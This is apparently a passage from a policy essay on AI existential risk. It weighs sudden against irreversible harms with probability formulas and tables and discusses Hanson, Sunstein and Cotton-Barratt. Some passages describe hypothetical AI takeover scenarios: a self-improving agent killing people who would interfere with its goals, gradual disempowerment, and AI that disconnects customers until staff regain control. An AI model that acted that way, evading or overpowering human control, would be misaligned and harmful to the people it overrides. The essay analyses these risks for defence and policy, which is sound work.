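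Kapoor and Narayanan offer a test that could separate the two cases, though they don't use it this way. They count an intervention as more extraordinary if it acts on harm that nobody has yet demonstrated, restricts people who wouldn't cause the harm themselves, or bypasses normal lawmaking. They also want a stronger justification when a less restrictive alternative exists, such as resilience. None of these conditions mentions irreversibility, but whether resilience is a real alternative depends on it. If hospitals have good backups, it is. If a virus could kill nearly everyone, recovery plans are a poor substitute for stopping its release, so the same restriction would be easier to justify by their own test. (Screening orders for synthetic DNA, which they prefer, is prevention too.)

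### "We survived the last ones"

A commenter on *I don't get it, seriously I do not understand*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that alarm about AI is very likely to prove wrong. The commenter says people have predicted that hundreds or thousands of technologies would make things worse, and that nearly all these predictions were exaggerated or false.

The strength of this evidence depends on which technologies we count. Suppose there were 1,000, and none caused an existential catastrophe. If each had carried even a 0.3% risk, we would have had only about a 5% chance of surviving them all, so the record would be strong evidence that the typical risk is lower than that. But most of those technologies, such as the bicycle, could never have ended humanity. If only three could have, each might have carried a 63% risk and we would still have had about a 5% chance of surviving all three,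 so our survival rules out very little. The evidence is weaker still because we could only observe a record in which humanity survived.

The commenter recognizes the problem and calls the question of how special AI is the crux of the whole disagreement.

In *Foom Justifies AI Risk Efforts Now* (2017), Hanson compares AI to companies, cities and nations. These are more powerful than individuals, and in his view smarter, yet they stay mostly under control, and "none have so far destroyed the world". He explains that people restrain harmful organizations through law, competition, social norms and politics, without needing to understand their motives or approve each of their actions. This comparison is more informative than counting failed predictions because we can ask whether the same restraints would work on AI. They might work on a badly behaved AI company in 2026, but they would work less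 well if the courts, voters and competitors that apply them had come to depend on AI, as the theory of gradual disempowerment predicts. Sienicki and Sienicki likewise accept that aviation, medicine and nuclear power developed better safeguards over time, but point out that this doesn't show whether institutions will adapt well enough, or soon enough, to AI.

### "There won't be a sudden takeover, so nothing permanent will happen"

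Most of Hanson's essay concerns "foom", a scenario in which one small team's AI becomes more powerful than the rest of the world combined within hours or months. He thinks this is unlikely and concludes that work on AI risk may have much less value to society now. In *Why Not Wait On AI Risk?* (2022), he asks why early work on controlling AI should be especially valuable if AI isn't "unusually lumpy", meaning that it doesn't advance in unusually large jumps.

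Even if foom is unlikely, people could permanently lose control without any one system overtaking the world. *Some disjunctive reasons for urgency on AI risk*, a reply to Hanson, offers reasons for urgency other than foom.

Hanson knows that humans could also lose control slowly and permanently, but he doubts that a gradual handover would be bad enough to justify the effort of preventing it. He observes that every generation gradually loses control of the world to the next, and that wills and contracts have never prevented this. Some people want today's humans to keep control over all future generations, including robotic ones, but he finds that problem "very hard, and not obviously worth solving".

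That is a disagreement about values, and evidence about how fast AI is improving can't settle it. His comparison with earlier generations is also incomplete. Parents usually hand the world to children they have raised, who share many of their concerns and often look after them. A reader who accepts that arrangement can still object to losing control to AI systems that do neither. Someone who reads only the headline conclusion, that AI risk matters mainly if foom is likely, could miss this question.

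### Prevention, response and resilience in one formula

The three layers of defence that Cotton-Barratt and colleagues describe also provide a way to keep speed and recovery apart, at least for extinction. Let c be the chance that a danger gets past prevention and causes a catastrophe, g the chance that the catastrophe then gets past the response and becomes global, and e the chance that it then gets past resilience too and leads to extinction. The chance of extinction is

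c × g × e

Suppose these three probabilities are 20%, 10% and 5%, so that multiplying them gives a risk of 0.1%. Halving any of the three halves the risk. Cotton-Barratt and his colleagues therefore recommend asking which probability we can halve the most times with the money available, rather than which we can reduce by the most percentage points. Cutting e by 2.5 points, from 5% to 2.5%, halves the risk, while cutting c by 2.5 points, from 20% to 17.5%, reduces it by only an eighth.

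Speed mostly affects g. An epidemic grows through many small steps, so people have many chances to slow it, and an early response can achieve far more than a late one. A large asteroid does global damage at once, so g is close to 1 and there is little point in spending money to lower it. The paper still recommends securing food production so that people could survive an impact, as well as finding and deflecting asteroids. A high g does not show that e is also high, so the suddenness of a catastrophe does not by itself justify preventing it at any cost.

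They also consider an AI agent that unexpectedly improves itself and then kills people to stop them interfering with its goals. Here g may be high because an improvement in an algorithm could multiply the agent's power in a single step. But e may be high for a different reason: the agent would be trying to reach everyone and could anticipate the survivors' plans.

With enough money, they would put a substantial share into every layer, because the cheapest improvements in any one layer soon run out. A small budget may do more good in a single layer. The formula doesn't account for measures that help one layer and harm another, or for permanent losses short of extinction.

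### Adding losses that need no catastrophe

Sienicki and Sienicki's formula, given earlier as p × (1 − Q) + r, includes those losses. It follows from the basic rules of probability. Let C be a civilization-scale catastrophe caused by AI, and E any existential outcome. Every future that includes E either includes C or doesn't, so

P(E) = P(E and C) + P(E and not C)

The chance that both E and C happen is the chance of C multiplied by the chance of E if C happens. Substituting this gives

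P(E) = P(C) × P(E | C) + P(E and not C)

Here P(C) is the earlier p, P(E | C) is 1 − Q (the chance that a catastrophe is final), and the last term is r. The formula holds for any values and doesn't assume that the causes are independent.

It would be easy to read the two terms as sudden risk and gradual risk, but either term can include both.

| | Catastrophe that proves final | Permanent loss without a catastrophe |
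|---|---|---|
| **Sudden** | An engineered virus kills everyone within months. | Officers use AI to seize power overnight without bloodshed, and nobody can ever remove them. |
| **Gradual** | Decades of failures in power, trade and farming ruin civilization, and survivors can't rebuild it. | Institutions hand over decisions until people can't take them back, while everyone stays well fed. |

Suppose, using invented numbers, that there is a 10% chance of a catastrophe, a 5% chance that it would be permanent, and a 1% chance of permanent loss without one. Permanent loss without a catastrophe deserves attention because it would then be twice as likely as permanent loss from one, which has a 0.5% chance.

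| Policy | Calculation | Existential risk |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 10% × 5% + 1% | 1.5% |
| Halve the chance of a catastrophe | 5% × 5% + 1% | 1.25% |
| Halve the chance that it proves final | 10% × 2.5% + 1% | 1.25% |
| Halve the chance of permanent loss without one | 10% × 5% + 0.5% | 1% |

Better prevention of catastrophes and better recovery from them each reduce the risk of permanent loss by 0.25 percentage points. Halving the 1% risk of permanent loss without a catastrophe reduces it by 0.5 points. A government that prevented every catastrophe would still face that 1% risk, but it might think it had eliminated the risk if it assumed that permanent losses must begin with a catastrophe.

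Cost also matters. Backups and vaccines are familiar, but nobody yet has a proven way to halve the risk of gradual disempowerment. If halving that risk cost more than twice as much as halving the chance of a catastrophe, the money would do more good spent against catastrophes.

The formula also exposes a trap in measuring success. Suppose the 10% consists of a 6% chance of a catastrophe from which people nearly always recover, such as a worldwide cyberattack, and a 4% chance of something worse. If the cyberattack has a 1% chance of proving final and the worse disaster an 11% chance, the first term is still 0.5%:

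(6% × 1%) + (4% × 11%) = 0.06% + 0.44%

Now suppose better security prevents the cyberattack entirely. Existential risk falls to 4% × 11% + 1% = 1.44%. But the chance that a catastrophe would be final rises from 5% to 11%, because only the worse kind remains, even though nobody is less prepared than before. A minister who judged the programme by the second figure alone might cancel it, which is why Sienicki and Sienicki warn against using the chance of recovery on its own as a measure of safety.

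A minister who counted only catastrophes would make the opposite mistake. The chance of a catastrophe has fallen by 60%, but existential risk has fallen by only 4%. Preventing a quarter of the worse disasters would have lowered existential risk by 0.11 percentage points, nearly twice as much as preventing all the cyberattacks.

There are still good reasons to prevent recoverable disasters. They can kill millions of people even if civilization recovers. They can also weaken defences against later disasters. Cotton-Barratt and his colleagues describe the deadliest accident in aviation history, in which two planes collided on a runway after a terrorist attack at a different airport. The attack had diverted so many flights to the airport where they collided that planes could no longer use separate routes for taxiing and take-off.

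### Matching measures to harms

Speed tells planners how much they must finish in advance, and recoverability tells them how much they can rely on repair.

| Harm | Example | Measures to emphasize |
|---|---|---|
| Sudden and recoverable | An attack shuts down payments | Offline backups, manual procedures, emergency loans, faster patching |
| Sudden and irreversible | An engineered pandemic that could kill everyone | Screening and access limits set in advance, automatic safeguards, some refuges |
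| Gradual and recoverable | Automation raises unemployment | Monitoring, experiments with policy, income support, retraining |
| Gradual and irreversible | Institutions lose the ability to work without AI | Retained expertise, effective rights of appeal, independent infrastructure, regular tests |

These are priorities, and most harms need some prevention and some resilience. For the payments attack, whatever can easily be prevented is still worth preventing. For the pandemic, refuges might save a few people even if everything else failed. However, Cotton-Barratt and his colleagues cite a researcher who doubts that more shelters would add much, because isolated peoples, submarine crews and existing shelters already provide similar protection.

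OpenAI's approach of learning from each release suits the third row best. It can also help with the fourth, but only if somebody checks what users have lost as well as what the model gets wrong. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that protections against gradual disempowerment may have to work long before any crisis. For example, a tax office could keep a team that handles some returns without AI, even in years when this looks like a waste of money. Such a team could count as resilience, because it is a means of recovery, or as prevention, because keeping it stops a temporary dependence from becoming permanent.

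A hospital with enough fallback capacity to run for a week without AI can survive an outage, and it can also keep running after switching off a system that starts behaving dangerously. But the fallback can fail for both purposes. If it runs on the same network as the AI system, one attack could disable them together. Cotton-Barratt and his colleagues similarly advise against using computers to store plans for a power cut.

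Some measures do conflict. Travel restrictions might slow a pandemic but delay research on a treatment. Pachocki describes a harder conflict within AI development. He thinks the strongest argument for quickly training much smarter models is that people will need them to defend against other AI. He also wants OpenAI to hold back further scaling when necessary, and says the need for defence mustn't become an excuse for recklessness.

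Considering which losses are recoverable can help with part of the decision whether to train a more dangerous model or wait. Pachocki says there is a narrow window in which to secure critical systems with the best models already available, and that work doesn't require training a more dangerous one. If delaying the next model means another year of ransomware attacks, people will lose money and some will die, but society can recover. A substantial chance of permanently losing control of the new model would be much worse. The choice becomes very difficult if an opponent is close to building a weapon that only the new model could stop. Both options then risk an irreversible loss, and the company or government would have to judge which risk is larger.

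### Two kinds of precaution

In *Irreversible and Catastrophic*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2006) proposes separate rules for irreversible harms and catastrophic harms. Under his Irreversible Harm Precautionary Principle, regulators who don't know how large or likely an irreversible harm is should pay to keep the option of preventing it later. Under his Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle, regulators should take special care against the worst case, partly because people tend to underestimate the expected value of catastrophic losses.

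Neither principle depends on speed, and applied to AI, they would support different measures in different cases. The irreversible harm principle is based on option value, so it supports delaying the release of a model's weights while nobody knows how dangerous they are, even if a catastrophe seems unlikely. If AI could help criminals shut down every bank in a country, the catastrophic harm principle supports spending heavily on spare systems, even though engineers could eventually restore the banks. Both principles apply to an engineered pandemic. Speed matters mainly for the irreversible harm principle, because an option to prevent harm later is useless if regulators can't use it before the point of no return.

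Sunstein warns that irreversible harms may lie on every side of a decision, and that regulation itself may cause some of them. He also warns that removing the worst case may create more serious problems than it solves. Suppose a two-year pause in AI development would delay by two years a drug that saves 100,000 lives a year. The 200,000 resulting deaths would be irreversible. The pause might still be right, since it might prevent something far worse, but its supporters can't claim that we could simply undo it if the danger turned out to be imaginary.

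Regulators applying the principles therefore have to do more than find an irreversible harm on one side. They have to ask how large each irreversible loss is, who suffers it, and whether a less drastic precaution would keep the same options open.

### When nobody knows the probabilities

Narayanan and Kapoor would probably object to putting any of this in percentages. Austin ML Journal Club's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), a summary of their essay, explains that insurers can set prices from records of past accidents, while estimates of AI risk have no comparable basis. In the essay itself, Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that drastic interventions meant to control superintelligence would make things much worse. If nobody knows how likely a catastrophe is, or whether people would recover from it, sorting harms into categories may only make guesses look scientific.

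This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to use the formula to divide a budget. Two advisers might agree that there is a 1% chance of permanent loss without a catastrophe. One thinks there is a 10% chance of a catastrophe and a 5% chance that it would prove final, so the first term is 0.5% and the second, at 1%, deserves more attention if the costs are equal. The other puts these figures at 30% and 10%, which makes the first term 3% and reverses the priorities, though both advisers may lack good grounds for their numbers.

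People who separate sudden catastrophes from irreversible ones may still disagree about how likely each is, but they can see what they disagree about. They can also make progress without agreeing on a probability. They can ask whether the country would have enough left to rebuild if all the damage from an attack arrived at once, and who would do a ministry's work if it wanted to stop using AI in five years. Officials can check partial answers to both questions, and the answers don't depend on when AGI arrives.

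Sienicki and Sienicki suggest estimating narrower quantities, such as the chance that monitors detect a particular dangerous behaviour in time and the chance that they can then stop it. Suppose a power company runs 50 exercises in which an AI system begins to disconnect customers. Staff notice in time in 40 of them and regain control in 28 of those, so they stop the problem in 56% of the exercises. The company can then find out whether better alarms or better training would improve that figure more. This fits Narayanan and Kapoor's recommendation to make reducing uncertainty a policy goal.

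Unclear evidence about whether a harm is reversible is a reason to lean towards caution, provided the caution doesn't itself create something irreversible. A government that wrongly treats a recoverable harm as irreversible may waste money and restrict people needlessly, but it can often change course, which it may not be able to do after the opposite mistake. Fallback systems, staff who can work without AI and restrictions that expire unless a legislature renews them are fairly safe in this respect, because a government could abandon them if it turned out to be wrong about the danger.

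Exercises are least useful for the largest harms. A power company can practise operating without one of its AI systems, and a country can perhaps prepare in the same way for the loss of its power company. Nobody can rehearse a worldwide collapse or a contest with an AI far more capable than the people running the exercise. For those cases, planners must rely on arguments about what would remain and who could use it.
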